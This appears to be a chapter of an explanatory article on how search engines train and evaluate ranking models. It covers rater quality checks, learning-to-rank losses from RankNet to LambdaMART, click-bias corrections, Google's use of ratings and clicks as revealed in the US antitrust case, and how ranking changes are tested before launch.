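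Neither figure applies directly to search ratings. Choosing a grade for an easy query takes a few seconds, so a rater gains little by asking a chatbot. Researching a site's reputation takes much longer, so the temptation is greater. A copied summary may have a recognisable style, but a click on "Highly Meets" looks the same whether the rater or a chatbot chose it, so chatbot use is also harder to detect in ratings.

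Ordinary quality checks can reward the practice. A chatbot will pass many gold questions, since those have clear answers. Suppose three raters judge each item and two of them secretly copy from the same model. The two always agree, so the majority vote is always the model's answer. If the model and the honest rater are each right 80% of the time, the vote is also right 80% of the time, whereas three independent raters with that accuracy would reach about 90%. Kappa between the two copiers is 1, which means perfect agreement. Dawid and Skene's method would probably rate the copiers as more reliable than the honest rater.

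A company can look for raters who agree with each other, or with a popular chatbot, much more often than their accuracy would explain. It can also write gold questions that the leading chatbots get wrong but a person can answer by opening the page, such as whether a shop's order form still works. The company needs to replace these questions regularly, because newer chatbots may answer them correctly.

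## Training a ranking model on ratings

Once a company has ratings it trusts, it can train a ranking model on them. A traditional model takes the signals for each query-page pair as a list of numbers, called features, and turns them into a single score. Chapelle and Chang describe 700 features in the data that Yahoo released.

Some of Yahoo's features come from clicks, such as the share of users who clicked a page after seeing it in the results. A model trained to predict only ratings can therefore still use user behaviour as input.

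Training changes the model's settings in many small steps, each meant to reduce the error. A formula called the loss function measures the error, and engineers define this formula in three main ways.

### Predicting a rating, a preference or a whole list

In *pointwise* training, the model is trained to predict the rating of each result separately. The loss might be the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings. The method is simple, and its scores are comparable across queries, which helps if the search engine has to decide whether any result is good enough to show.

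The drawback of pointwise training is that its loss ignores order. Suppose raters gave page A a 3 and page B a 2. One model predicts 2.4 for A and 2.6 for B, so its total squared error is 0.72, but it ranks the lower-rated page first. Another predicts 1.2 and 0.4, which gives the right order but an error of 5.8. Pointwise training favours the first model, although the second is more useful to searchers.

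*Pairwise* training takes two results for the same query and teaches the model only which one should rank higher. Five results rated 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0 give nine usable pairs, because the two rated 0 are tied. The method compares results only within a query, so a strict rater who marks everything for one query a grade too low does little harm. The usable pairs stay the same unless results that deserved different grades both receive the lowest one.

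*Listwise* training calculates one loss from all the results for a query. ListNet, for example, converts ratings of 3, 0 and 2 into shares of 70.5%, 3.5% and 25.9%, and trains the model until its scores convert into similar shares. Other listwise methods train the model to maximise a smoothed version of nDCG.

The evidence for the listwise approach is mixed, though it sounds best because users see lists. Chapelle and Chang cite a study in which one listwise method beat squared error by 15.8% in nDCG on a small TREC collection. On the researchers' own web search data, the two methods gave similar results. The choice of loss seems to matter less with enough ratings than it did on the small research collections.

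### The RankNet loss

The best-known pairwise method came from Microsoft. Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, introduced RankNet, a neural network that scores each result separately but learns from pairs. Let *s*_A and *s*_B be the model's scores for pages A and B. RankNet uses the logistic function to turn the difference between them into a probability that A should rank higher:

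P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Adding the same amount to both scores changes neither the probability nor the order.

Now suppose raters judged A to be better. A good model should give that outcome a high probability, and it should do so for as many pairs as possible. One way to express this is to multiply the probabilities for all the pairs and look for the model with the largest product. Multiplying millions of fractions is awkward, so engineers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and reverse the sign so that smaller is better. The loss for one pair is then

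loss = −ln P(A beats B) = ln(1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B))

Suppose the model gives the better page a score of 1.0 and the worse page 1.5. The difference is −0.5, so the probability of the right order is 1 / (1 + e^0.5), or 0.38, and the loss is −ln 0.38, or 0.97.

The gradient measures how the loss responds to a small change in each score. For this formula, its size is 1 − P, which is 0.62 here. A small increase in A's score reduces the loss by about 0.62 times that increase, and an equal decrease in B's score has the same effect. Training therefore pushes A's score up and B's score down equally. Because the scores start in the wrong order, they first move towards each other, then cross and separate.

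The push is still 0.5 when the scores are equal, so training continues to separate them. It falls to 0.05 once A leads by 3, so other pairs can have more influence on training.

When the model puts a pair in the wrong order by a wide margin, the loss grows roughly in proportion to the gap between the two scores. A gap of 10 gives a loss of about 10, compared with 100 for a squared loss. Burges and colleagues expected this to make RankNet less sensitive to wrong labels, which is useful because even careful raters often disagree.

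As with single ratings, the target can reflect divided opinion. If three out of four raters prefer A to B, engineers can set the target to 0.75 instead of 1, and the loss is then lowest when A's score is 1.10 higher than B's. Score differences add up, so if A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.6, A beats C with probability 0.69. But no set of scores can match the preferences of raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The reward models behind chatbots commonly use the same formula.

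The 2005 paper used Microsoft search data covering 17,004 queries, with up to 1,000 results each. Raters had graded some of the results from 1 to 5, and the researchers gave every unrated result a 0, even if the page was good.

*RankNet*, a Microsoft Research retrospective by Chris Burges, reports that the network produced better rankings than the company's previous system and trained in a couple of hours on one machine, while the old system had needed several days on a cluster of computers.

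### Weighting each pair by its effect on nDCG

RankNet counts a mistake at the bottom of the list as heavily as one at the top. Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, gives an example of why this is a problem. Two relevant results are at positions 1 and 15, with irrelevant ones between them, so 13 pairs are in the wrong order. Moving the first result down to position 4 and the second up to position 10 reduces the number of wrong pairs to 11, which is an improvement by RankNet's measure. But the list's nDCG falls from 0.77 to 0.44, and a user who reads only the top three results now finds nothing useful.

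A training method that makes small changes and follows the slope can't optimise nDCG directly, because nDCG has no slope to follow. *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions*, by Burges, Ragno and Le, points out that such measures depend on the scores only through the order they produce. For example, if a page scores 1.0 and the page above it scores 1.5, raising the lower score to 1.1 doesn't change nDCG, but raising it past 1.5 makes nDCG jump.

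LambdaRank avoids this problem by multiplying RankNet's push for each pair by the amount nDCG would change if the two results swapped places. The table applies this to the pair above, with scores of 1.0 and 1.5, at different positions in a list whose best possible DCG is 10.

| Better result | Worse result | Change in nDCG from a swap | RankNet push | LambdaRank push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated 3, at rank 2 | Rated 0, at rank 1 | 0.258 | 0.62 | 0.161 |
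| Rated 3, at rank 10 | Rated 0, at rank 9 | 0.008 | 0.62 | 0.005 |
| Rated 1, at rank 2 | Rated 0, at rank 1 | 0.037 | 0.62 | 0.023 |
| Rated 3, at rank 10 | Rated 0, at rank 1 | 0.498 | 0.62 | 0.310 |

A mistake at the top of the list gets about 30 times as much weight as the same mistake at ranks 9 and 10. Each result belongs to many pairs, so the program adds up the adjustments from all of them before changing the model. This also made training much faster. Doubling the number of results per query roughly quadrupled the training time with RankNet's original procedure, but roughly doubled it with the new one.

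The weighting was a practical trick, and nobody had proved that it would maximise nDCG. Burges and his co-workers tested it by moving a trained model's settings slightly in many random directions and checking that nDCG fell each time. Burges calculated that 459 such checks without a rise give 99% confidence that fewer than one direction in a hundred would improve the model. The test doesn't rule out a better model with very different settings.

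Microsoft then found that boosted regression trees suited its data better. A regression tree sorts results through a series of tests on their features, such as whether the query appears in the title, and gives the same number to every result that ends up in the same group. A *boosted* model adds together the numbers from hundreds of small trees. When Microsoft's researchers used boosted trees to predict which of the five grades a result deserved, the trees beat LambdaRank's neural network, even though this approach didn't compare pairs of results.

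LambdaMART combines the trees with LambdaRank's weighted pushes:

1. Score every result with the trees built so far, and sort the results for each query.
2. For each result, add up the weighted pushes from all the pairs it belongs to.
3. Build a small tree that predicts those pushes from the results' features.
4. Add a fraction of the new tree's output to the scores, and start again.

Each tree corrects some of the mistakes left by earlier trees. Because each tree is built from all the queries at once, it can worsen the rankings for a few queries if overall ranking quality improves.

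A combination of LambdaMART models won the main track of Yahoo's 2010 contest, for which 1,055 teams had registered. Chapelle and Chang say the margin was slight. Microsoft Research says that Bing was using boosted trees about five years later, when Burges wrote his account. Burges thought that fast training, which allows more experiments and more data, had mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

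### Fine-tuning a language model

People have to design each feature that a LambdaMART model uses, whereas a language model works directly on the text. BERT, which Google researchers published in 2018, first learns by predicting hidden words in a large body of ordinary writing, which requires no ratings. Engineers can then fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples of a particular task.

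To train a language model for ranking, developers join the query and a passage into one piece of text, and the model outputs a single score for it. They compare the scores with the ratings using a pointwise, pairwise or listwise loss, as they can with decision trees, and then adjust the model's weights slightly to reduce that loss.

The model has less to learn from ratings than before, because it has already learned from ordinary text that "physician" and "doctor" mean nearly the same thing. It mainly has to learn what makes one passage a better answer than another. In the BERT experiment by Iturra-Bocaz and colleagues, 5,000 training examples were enough for the model to beat an untrained keyword method, provided the examples covered many different queries.

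A model that processes the query and the passage together can compare them word by word, but it can't start until the query arrives, and it has to run once for every candidate. A *dual encoder* is much faster. It converts the query and the page separately into lists of numbers, which engineers treat as positions in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. The search engine can calculate every page's position in advance. When a query comes in, it converts only the query and looks for nearby pages.

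Google's RankEmbed works this way, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), notes of a conversation between Nayak, Google's lawyers and the expert witness James Allan. The notes describe RankEmbed as extremely fast and good on common queries, but sometimes poor on rare ones. At the 2023 trial, however, Nayak had said that RankEmbedBERT, a later version built on BERT, particularly helped with rare queries. Both statements could be true if BERT improved the answers to rare queries but they were still worse than the answers to common ones.

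### Using a slow model to train a fast one

The most accurate models are often too slow to run on every search. In the afternoon session of the *Transcript of Bench Trial* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2023), Nayak agreed that RankBrain, one of Google's neural ranking models, takes too much computation to run on hundreds of results. Google uses it on only the top 20 or 30. Larger language models are even harder to use in a search that has to finish in under a second.

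Engineers can use distillation, in which a large model, the teacher, produces training data for a small one, the student. They fine-tune the teacher on human ratings, have it score a huge number of unrated results, and train the student to reproduce those scores. Only the student has to run when somebody searches.

Suppose the teacher gives two pages scores of 2.1 and 0.4, a lead of 1.7 for the first. The student gives them 0.9 and 0.6, a lead of 0.3. A common loss is the squared difference between the leads, here (1.7 − 0.3)², or 1.96. The student already has the pages in the right order, but this loss also trains it to score the first page much higher than the second. Human grades of 3 and 2 would have shown only that the first page was one grade better.

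With distillation, a company that can afford 100,000 ratings might train its student model on 50 million examples scored by the teacher model. Those scores add no new human judgement, so they repeat any bias the teacher learned from the raters, even though they look consistent.

A company can also distil a competitor's system by collecting its rankings and training a model to imitate them. According to the call notes, a few hundred combinations of queries and results are enough to approximate some of Google's signals. Google had a reason to stress this danger, because it was resisting an order to share data. In its 2025 remedies opinion, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered Google to give qualified competitors, at least twice, the click and query data behind RankEmbed. The plaintiffs had already conceded that Google could withhold the raters' scores, so a competitor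 that wants to repeat the whole training method will have to buy its own ratings.

### How ratings entered Google's models

Yahoo and Microsoft said openly that they trained their search engines on ratings. Google was slower to use machine learning and has said less about it. For years its engineers wrote ranking functions by hand, though they let programs set some of the numbers in them. Nayak said they had used methods such as decision trees before 2015. They began using deep learning, which relies on large neural networks, with RankBrain in 2015, a decade after Microsoft published RankNet.

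Google still limits the role of neural networks. One reason given in a 2019 presentation shown at the trial was that deep learning was "still a black box".

The six components on Oard's list use ratings in different ways.

| Component | How Google uses ratings |
|---|---|
| RankBrain | Fine-tunes the model on them |
| DeepRank, which applies BERT to ranking | Fine-tunes the model on them |
| RankEmbedBERT | Trains on them, along with documents, queries and clicks |
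| Navboost, which is built on clicks | Sets parameters to maximise the ratings of the results |
| QBST and Term Weighting | Trains the step that feeds these signals into the ranking |

The 2025 opinion confirms the entry for RankEmbedBERT and adds that the click data are a portion of 70 days of search logs. Nayak had testified under cross-examination that Google first trains RankEmbedBERT on clicks and queries, then fine-tunes it on ratings.

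He also agreed that Google couldn't train RankBrain on ratings alone. He gave no reason, but an internal newsletter that the government's lawyer read to him suggests one. According to the newsletter, understanding language takes a lot of computation and a modest amount of data, while knowing about the world takes as much data as possible. In the newsletter's account, DeepRank could learn the language and common sense that raters use to guess what is relevant, but not everything needed to predict what users prefer. Sixteen thousand raters can't cover every subject that people search for.

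Clicks have enough coverage to train a ranking model, but Google avoids training models only to predict them. According to the notes published by the U.S. Department of Justice, it considers clicks easy to manipulate and a poor measure of whether users have a better experience. Fine-tuning on ratings may be a way to correct a model that has learned from clicks, though this is not explicit in the trial documents.

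Fine-tuning a model on ratings to correct it can also introduce faults, because the model may reproduce the raters' weaknesses. The government's lawyer asked Nayak about someone who had hung a 500-pound picture and would therefore judge search results on the task better than a rater who hadn't. Nayak replied that raters stand in for typical users, most of whom have never done it either. That is reasonable for hanging a picture, but less so for a query that mostly specialists type. A 2018 Google document quoted by Oard warned that raters "may not understand technical queries" and couldn't accurately judge how popular anything was.

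### Reading Google's denials

Since at least 2020, Google has publicly denied using ratings directly to rank search results. *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better* (Sullivan, 2020) has a section headed "Ratings are not used directly for search ranking". Danny Sullivan, then Google's public liaison for search, pointed out that people could not keep rating hundreds of billions of changing pages.

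That heading can be true of a search engine that trains on ratings. Suppose its model scores pages on only two features, how well they match the words of the query and how reliable the site is. At first, a page's score is 2 times its match plus 1 times its reliability. Pages A and B are results for one query, and a rater has judged A better. Pages C and D are results for another query, and nobody has rated them.

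| Page | Word match | Reliability | Score before training | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, rated better | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| B, rated worse | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.50 | 1.41 |
| C, unrated | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.30 | 1.37 |
| D, unrated | 0.55 | 0.25 | 1.35 | 1.26 |

The RankNet push for A and B is 0.62, as before. A is the more reliable page and B is the better word match, so one training step lowers the multiplier for word match to 1.78 and raises the one for reliability to 1.12. B still ranks above A, but C now ranks above D, although no rater has looked at C or D.

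The step in this example is far larger than a real one. Burges typically multiplied each push by a number between 0.00001 and 0.001. A single rating therefore has almost no effect on any page, even the one the rater judged, but a consistent pattern across many thousands of ratings can change the order of results everywhere.

Sullivan was therefore right that a rater who dislikes a site can't push it down, which is what worries site owners most. The trial produced no evidence that Google looks up a page's rating when it ranks that page. But the post describes the purpose of ratings as measurement and doesn't mention training, so a reader would probably conclude that raters' opinions play no part in the ranking models. The trial record shows that they do. The record doesn't give the date when each component first used ratings, so it can't show exactly how much the post left out when Google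 published it.

### How much the ratings count

Nobody outside Google can say how much weight ratings have compared with clicks. The percentage of search logs that RankEmbed uses is redacted in the published opinion, and the figure was avoided in Nayak's cross-examination. The period the logs cover is also uncertain. The opinion gives 70 days, while the 2025 notes refer to a sample from a single month, perhaps because they describe different versions. The public documents also don't specify the number of ratings used in training or whether the loss is pointwise, pairwise or listwise.

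Even the missing percentages wouldn't show how much ratings influence the model. Suppose Google trained a model on a billion clicks and then fine-tuned it on a million ratings. Ratings would be about 0.1% of the examples, but fine-tuning can change a model's rankings a good deal with little data. The ratings' influence would depend on how long the fine-tuning lasted and how large its steps were.

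The most direct way to measure what ratings contribute is to train the same model with and without them and compare the results. Google's expert ran a similar test with user data. According to Oard's slides, retraining six components on less of this data changed the IS score by 0.113 points, with a margin of error of 0.117. Oard objected that many other components still benefited from the full data. Ratings also help train some of Google's components and are used to calculate the IS score, so the test may have missed some of what clicks contribute. The public record contains no similar experiment in which Google removed the ratings.

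The balance may also be changing. According to the call notes, Google has needed less and less log data for its machine learning models, and in January 2025 it was rethinking its search system from the ground up, with a larger role for language models. Needing fewer clicks doesn't necessarily mean relying more on raters, because a model can also learn from ordinary text or another model's scores.

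## Using clicks and other behaviour as training data

Clicks appeal to engineers because they are free, plentiful and recent, and because they come from the searchers themselves. However, a click depends on more than the page's quality. The search engine has to show the page, and the user has to notice it and like its title and description before reading it. If engineers treat every click as a sign of relevance, their model learns the biases of the old ranking along with users' preferences.

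### Why raw clicks mislead

The best-known problem is position bias. Pandu Nayak described an example from Google in the 2025 call whose notes the U.S. Department of Justice published. An early signal compared the number of clicks on a link with the number of times Google had shown it. For the query "currency conversion", the first result might be reasonable but no better than the second, and still get more clicks because of its position. A ranking built on that signal would keep the page at the top, where it would collect even more clicks. A Google engineer later wrote a version of the signal that accounted for position.

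Clicks are also missing for most of the web. At the 2023 trial in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Nayak testified that documents get clicks only if Google shows them. A page at rank 400 has no clicks whether it is excellent or useless, so its quality can't be determined from the click log, but raters can still judge it.

Nayak also said that clicks favour stale pages, because old pages have had longer to collect them. Suppose an old page has 10,000 clicks from 100,000 showings and a new one has 50 clicks from 250. The old page has 200 times as many clicks, but people click the new one twice as often when it is shown. Dividing clicks by showings corrects this, but only after the search engine has shown the new page enough times to measure its click rate.

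Finally, clicks are easy to fake. A site owner can pay people, or write software, to search for a phrase and click on a particular page. Influencing ratings is harder because the site owner doesn't choose which pages the raters see.

### What eye tracking revealed about clicks

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, recorded students' eye movements while they used Google to answer ten questions. The first phase produced usable eye recordings from 29 students and the second from 16. In the second phase, one group saw Google's normal order, while a program secretly swapped the top two results for another group and reversed the order of the whole page for a third. None of the students suspected that the results had been changed.

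The students looked at the first and second results about equally often, but they clicked the first far more. Google may simply have put the better result first, so the researchers shuffled the results and asked other people to order them by how promising they looked. By these judgements, the students showed what the researchers call trust bias. They clicked too often on highly ranked links, even when they had looked at a more relevant one.

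The students still responded to quality. When the order of the results was reversed, the average rank of a clicked result went from 2.66 to 4.03, and clicks per query fell from 0.80 to 0.64. Clicks also depended on the quality of the other results on the page, so a click on a mediocre result may only mean that the others looked worse.

For these reasons, a click is a poor substitute for a grade, but it can suggest which of two results a user preferred. The students mostly read from the top down. Before clicking the third result, they had looked at the second 83% of the time and the first 74%. Someone who clicks only the third result has therefore probably seen the first two, which suggests they preferred the third to either of them. Joachims and colleagues found that preferences inferred this way matched the judges' opinions reasonably well on average. The click is weaker evidence about the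 fourth result, because students had looked at the result just below a click only about half the time.

The study was small, and its participants were students using a desktop page of about ten links with the advertisements removed. The percentages may be quite different on a phone or on a page with an AI-written answer at the top.

The earlier studies cited in the paper disagree about how useful reading time is as an alternative to clicks. In one, people spent longer on news stories that interested them. In another, on search, reading time varied so much between people and tasks that it did not indicate relevance.

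### Correcting clicks for position

Pairs of clicked and skipped results can train a pairwise model such as RankNet, but Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) point out in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* that these pairs always contradict the order on the page. A click on the third result can show that it is better than a skipped first result, but a click on the first result produces no pair because there is nothing above it to skip. A model trained only on such pairs therefore tends to reverse the ranking.

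Their alternative keeps every click and corrects for the chance that the user looked at that position. It assumes that people click a result if they look at it and like what they see, and that the chance of looking depends only on its rank. Let *p* be the chance that a user looks at a given rank, and let *r* be the share of people who would click the result if they looked at it. Then

P(click) = *p* × *r*

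If the search engine shows the result *N* times at that rank, the expected number of clicks is *N* × *p* × *r*. Dividing each click by *p* removes the effect of rank, because the total is then *N* × *r* on average, which is the number of clicks the result would have received if everyone had looked at it.

Suppose a search engine shows two results 1,000 times each, one at rank 1 and the other at rank 5.

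| Rank | Chance that a user looks | Clicks | Raw click rate | Corrected clicks | Corrected click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 200 | 0.20 | 200 ÷ 1 = 200 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 20% | 60 | 0.06 | 60 ÷ 0.2 = 300 | 0.30 |

The result at rank 5 is better than the first result, even though the first got more than three times as many clicks. Only about 200 people looked at the result at rank 5, and 60 of them clicked it.

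During training, engineers can multiply the loss for each click by 1/*p*, so that a click at rank 5 counts five times as much as one at rank 1. They don't have to work out a click rate for every page, so the method works even for queries that occur only once. It also works when some clicks are accidental, as long as users who look at a good result are more likely to click it than users who look at a bad one.

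The correction makes the estimates less certain. In the example, the margin of error is about 0.07 for the corrected rate at rank 5 and 0.025 for the rate at rank 1. If users look at a rank only 1% of the time, a single click there counts as 100, and a few accidental clicks can distort the model. Engineers often set a minimum for *p*, such as 10%, and accept a little remaining bias.

In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, a model trained on raw clicks did better than the corrected model when there were few clicks. With more clicks, the corrected model came close to one trained on complete ratings, while the uncorrected model hardly improved. More data doesn't help with a page that users had no chance of seeing, because its *p* is zero and it has no clicks to correct.

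### Estimating the chance that someone looked

Most search companies can't track their users' eyes, so they estimate *p* from clicks. The most direct method is to move results. Suppose a result gets 200 clicks per 1,000 showings at rank 1. For a small random share of searches, the search engine swaps it with the result at rank 5, where it gets 40 clicks per 1,000 showings. Since the result is the same, the drop comes from position, and users look at rank 5 about 40/200, or 20%, as often as at rank 1. Only these ratios matter, because multiplying every *p* by the same number wouldn't change which ranking is best.

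Joachims and colleagues tried this on a working search engine for scientific articles. For seven days they swapped the top result with one from a random position among the first 21. They estimated that users looked at the lowest of these positions about 12% as often as at the first. They then trained a model on about 7,200 ordinary clicks collected over 21 days, and it significantly outperformed the engine's hand-tuned ranking in a live test.

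Swapping results gives some users a worse page. A company can avoid this by using logged results that appeared at different ranks for the same query, perhaps because it was testing two versions of its ranking. But the differences in rank may not be random. If a restaurant ranks higher for people nearby, some of its extra clicks come from being close rather than from being higher on the page. A company can also train one model to estimate relevance and the effect of position together.

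The comparison can depend heavily on the estimate of how often users look at each rank. If users in the example actually looked at the fifth result 30% of the time, its corrected rate would be 0.20 and the two results would be equally good. At 40% it would be 0.15, and the first result would be better. Overestimates do less harm than underestimates because they leave some of the old bias in place but don't overcorrect.

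Trust bias is a further problem because the formula assumes that rank affects only whether people look at a result. The eye-tracking study found that rank also affects what they click after looking. A swap experiment measures both effects together, and dividing by that measurement removes both only if trust increases clicks on good and bad results in the same proportion.

### The test on Baidu's searches

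Much of the evidence for these corrections came from simulations, in which researchers generate the clicks themselves and so know how the bias arose. The Chinese search company Baidu allowed a harder test by releasing records of 1.2 billion real searches from 2022, along with experts' ratings, from 0 to 4, of results for about 7,000 other sampled queries. Baidu's researchers reported that four correction methods did no better overall than a model trained on raw clicks.

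Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, found that putting the rated documents in random order scored better than any of the models in that experiment. Baidu's researchers had also copied their figures for position bias from a software library instead of measuring the bias in their own data. Hager and colleagues removed empty and placeholder results, estimated the bias in four ways, and trained ranking models with and without corrections on 1.8 million searches. They tested how well the models predicted clicks and how well their rankings matched the experts' ratings.

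The corrections consistently improved click prediction, but rankings improved slightly at best, and some became worse. The choice of loss function mattered much more. LambdaRank, which weights each pair by its effect on nDCG, did better than a listwise loss, which did better than a pointwise one.

The researchers also trained six language models from scratch, with these DCG scores for the top ten results:

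| Treatment of position bias | Pointwise loss | Listwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 7.25 | 8.48 |
| Divide clicks by the estimated chance of looking | 6.30 | 7.45 |
| Learn relevance and position bias together | 7.46 | 7.80 |

The best of the six models used no correction. Each method had only one model, so small differences such as 7.25 against 7.46 could be luck, but dividing by the estimated chance that a user looked at a result lowered the score by about one point with both loss functions. In the tests of smaller ranking models, an old word-matching formula that needs no training ranked results better than every model trained on clicks.

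All four estimates showed a strong position bias among Baidu's users, and they broadly agreed about its size. Hager and colleagues suggest several other explanations. Users may want different things than the experts do. The models also learned only from results in Baidu's top ten, while the experts rated documents drawn from the top 1,000, so the test contained many weak pages of a kind the models had rarely seen. Only 13% of the rated queries appeared in the training data.

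If users and experts disagree, the corrected models may be better for users in a way that the ratings can't show. If the models fail on unfamiliar pages, they really are worse at ranking a large set of candidates. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would need plenty of clicks and expert ratings for the same queries.

The result comes from a single search engine, and the researchers corrected only for position. A team in a public contest on the same data reported gains from also correcting for a result's height on the page and whether it contained media. Still, a company can't assume that a model that predicts clicks better will also rank results better. The company needs to check the ranking separately, which it can do with human raters.

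### Navboost and Glue

Google also uses clicks more simply, by counting them. Its Navboost system, which dates from about 2005 or earlier, is essentially a huge table that records how often users clicked each document for each query over the past 13 months. Google can look up a query to find the documents people chose, or a document to find the queries that led to it. In cross-examination before the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Nayak agreed that Navboost "memorizes" past clicks for past queries.

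Google counts clicks separately for different places and for phones and computers, because the same query can call for different results. In an example from an internal 2014 newsletter, desktop users who typed "norton pub" meant the Norton publishing company, while phone users wanted a pub called Norton. The most-clicked result on phones was a pub in Rochester, New York, which was useless to anyone outside the area. Dividing the data more finely addresses such problems but leaves fewer clicks in each count.

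Navboost is one of the signals that reduce tens of thousands of candidate documents to several hundred. It can't do this alone, because many documents have no clicks. Glue extends the same idea to the rest of the results page, including maps, images and answer boxes.

Until 2017, Navboost used 18 months of data. Google then cut this to 13 months, a reduction of 28%. Nayak described the cut as "about a third" and said that Google found no meaningful change in search quality. Before making the change, Google tested it on random traffic, in a side-by-side comparison with raters and in a live experiment. The smaller data table was also quicker to process, so engineers could try new ideas faster.

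The finding is plausible, because a million clicks on a query's results are enough to show which page people prefer, without another 400,000. But Google had reason to play down the value of clicks, and comparing 13 months of data with 18 months reveals little about how a search engine would do with a tenth as much data.

On long-tail queries, a single accidental click can outweigh the useful ones. Nayak said that understanding the language of the query matters more in those cases. Competitors nevertheless told the court that Google's data would help them most with these queries.

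The two positions are compatible. The court found that 13 months of Google's data equal more than 17 years of Bing's. If both search engines receive the same mix of queries, a query that Google receives 16 times in 13 months reaches Bing about once. Clicks from 16 searches are weak evidence, but stronger than clicks from one.

### What Google must share with competitors

The antitrust case against Google shows how valuable this data is to rivals. In 2024 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had illegally kept its monopoly, partly through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. The contracts brought Google more queries, and therefore more clicks. In its September 2025 remedies opinion, the court treated the click data as a benefit Google had gained from that illegal conduct and ordered it to share some of the data.

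The order covers the user data behind Glue and the clicks and queries used to train RankEmbed. Glue's records include the query, the user's location and type of device, the results on the page, and what the user clicked or hovered over. A witness from DuckDuckGo, a small search engine, said getting Google's data would probably speed up its work "by years". Google does not have to share its models or ranking signals. It also does not have to share the data it uses to train its Gemini models, because the plaintiffs had not shown that Google's larger supply of search data made its AI products better than rival products.

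Google doesn't have to share its raters' scores either, mainly because the plaintiffs didn't ask for them. This fits the court's reasoning, which concerned data Google had gained from users through unlawful contracts, not ratings it had bought.

The court thought Google's fear of imitation was overstated because competitors would still have to build their own technology and the order was meant to help them improve.

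The court took the privacy objection more seriously. A search about a rare illness from a small town can identify someone even without a name. One common safeguard is to release a query only if enough different people have made it. This removes many of the rare queries that competitors most want. When Google shared search data under a European law, its privacy filters excluded 99% of queries.

Under the final judgment that the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia entered in December 2025, a company must meet security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to US national security and show that it plans to compete in search or search advertising to receive the data. It must qualify again every year, because the court feared that some companies would take the data and drop their plans. The court expected Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to meet these requirements easily.

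Both sides appealed. In July 2026, the antitrust enforcers asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly ruling but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). In October, MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reported that Google had asked the court to overturn the ruling. If Google wins, the data-sharing order will lose its legal basis.

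The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They have also kept arguing in the trial court over what the remedies require. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports Google's complaint that the enforcers want measures beyond the court's order.

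## Using ratings to decide whether to launch a ranking change

Before Google makes a ranking change for everyone, such as demoting clickbait, it tries to find out whether the change would help searchers. It tests the change on stored ratings, asks raters to compare the old and new results, and tries the change on a small share of users. Experienced staff then review the evidence.

### From an idea to a launch

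The idea for a ranking change may come from the ratings. In a deposition that Oard quotes, Nayak said that Google often looks at queries with low IS scores to work out what it is missing.

The engineer runs the change on a stored set of perhaps 15,000 queries. Nayak told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that raters have already judged the current results for all of them. If the change only reorders the same pages, Google can score it at once. If it brings in pages that no rater has judged for that query, Google gets ratings for only those pages. With one rater per page, a change that brings 200 new pages into the top five needs 200 judgements, while rating the top five for every query would take 75,000.

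These tests need little or no approval, so engineers run many of them and may pick changes that scored well only by chance. If a useless change has a 1 in 40 chance of looking clearly better, an engineer who tries 40 useless versions should expect one, on average, to look clearly better. Testing the winner on different queries will usually expose the mistake.

Raters then see the current and proposed results side by side and choose between them. These tests are slower because raters have to judge every pair of lists from scratch. But the reasons raters give can reveal faults that don't show up in an average, for instance that the clickbait change also demotes satire.

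Google usually starts a live experiment with 0.1% of people and compares them with a control group that still gets the old results. It looks at what people click, how many searches they make, how long they take to click and whether they abandon a search. These measures can be ambiguous. Someone who abandons a search may have given up or found the answer on the results page.

Some live experiments show each user a single list that combines both rankings, instead of dividing the users between them, and Google works out from the clicks which ranking did better. In a common version of this method, a program builds the list in rounds. In each round it adds the best remaining page from each ranking, tossing a coin to decide which ranking goes first. Suppose the current ranking is P, Q, R and the new one is Q, S, P. If the new ranking wins both tosses, the list is Q, P, S, R, and a click on Q or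 S counts in favour of the new ranking. Because the same person chooses from both rankings, differences between people matter less, and the coin tosses even out position bias.

Live experiments can interfere with each other. Gary Illyes of Google's search team said in 2024 that the company very often has to withdraw experiments because two of them interact badly, Search Engine Roundtable reported. Google runs many experiments at once, which makes such conflicts plausible. Search Engine Land's *Inside Google's secret search systems* describes a list of nearly 1,200 Google experiments, of which more than 800 were active in June 2025.

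Finally, engineers and data scientists review the evidence with legal and privacy experts. Google says it launches a change only if it can show that the change makes things better for people. Nayak said reviewers also consider computing capacity, complexity and delay.

Raters judge the results but not how long they took to arrive, so delay is easy to neglect. Nayak recalled that a "latency tzar" used to report how much each launch would slow search down but couldn't really stop a launch, because quality came first. Search gradually became slower, and in June 2017 Google found that Bing's results reached mobile browsers about 300 milliseconds sooner than its own. More recently, Google has given each team a limit on the delay it may add, which Nayak said seems to work better.

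### Google's yearly counts

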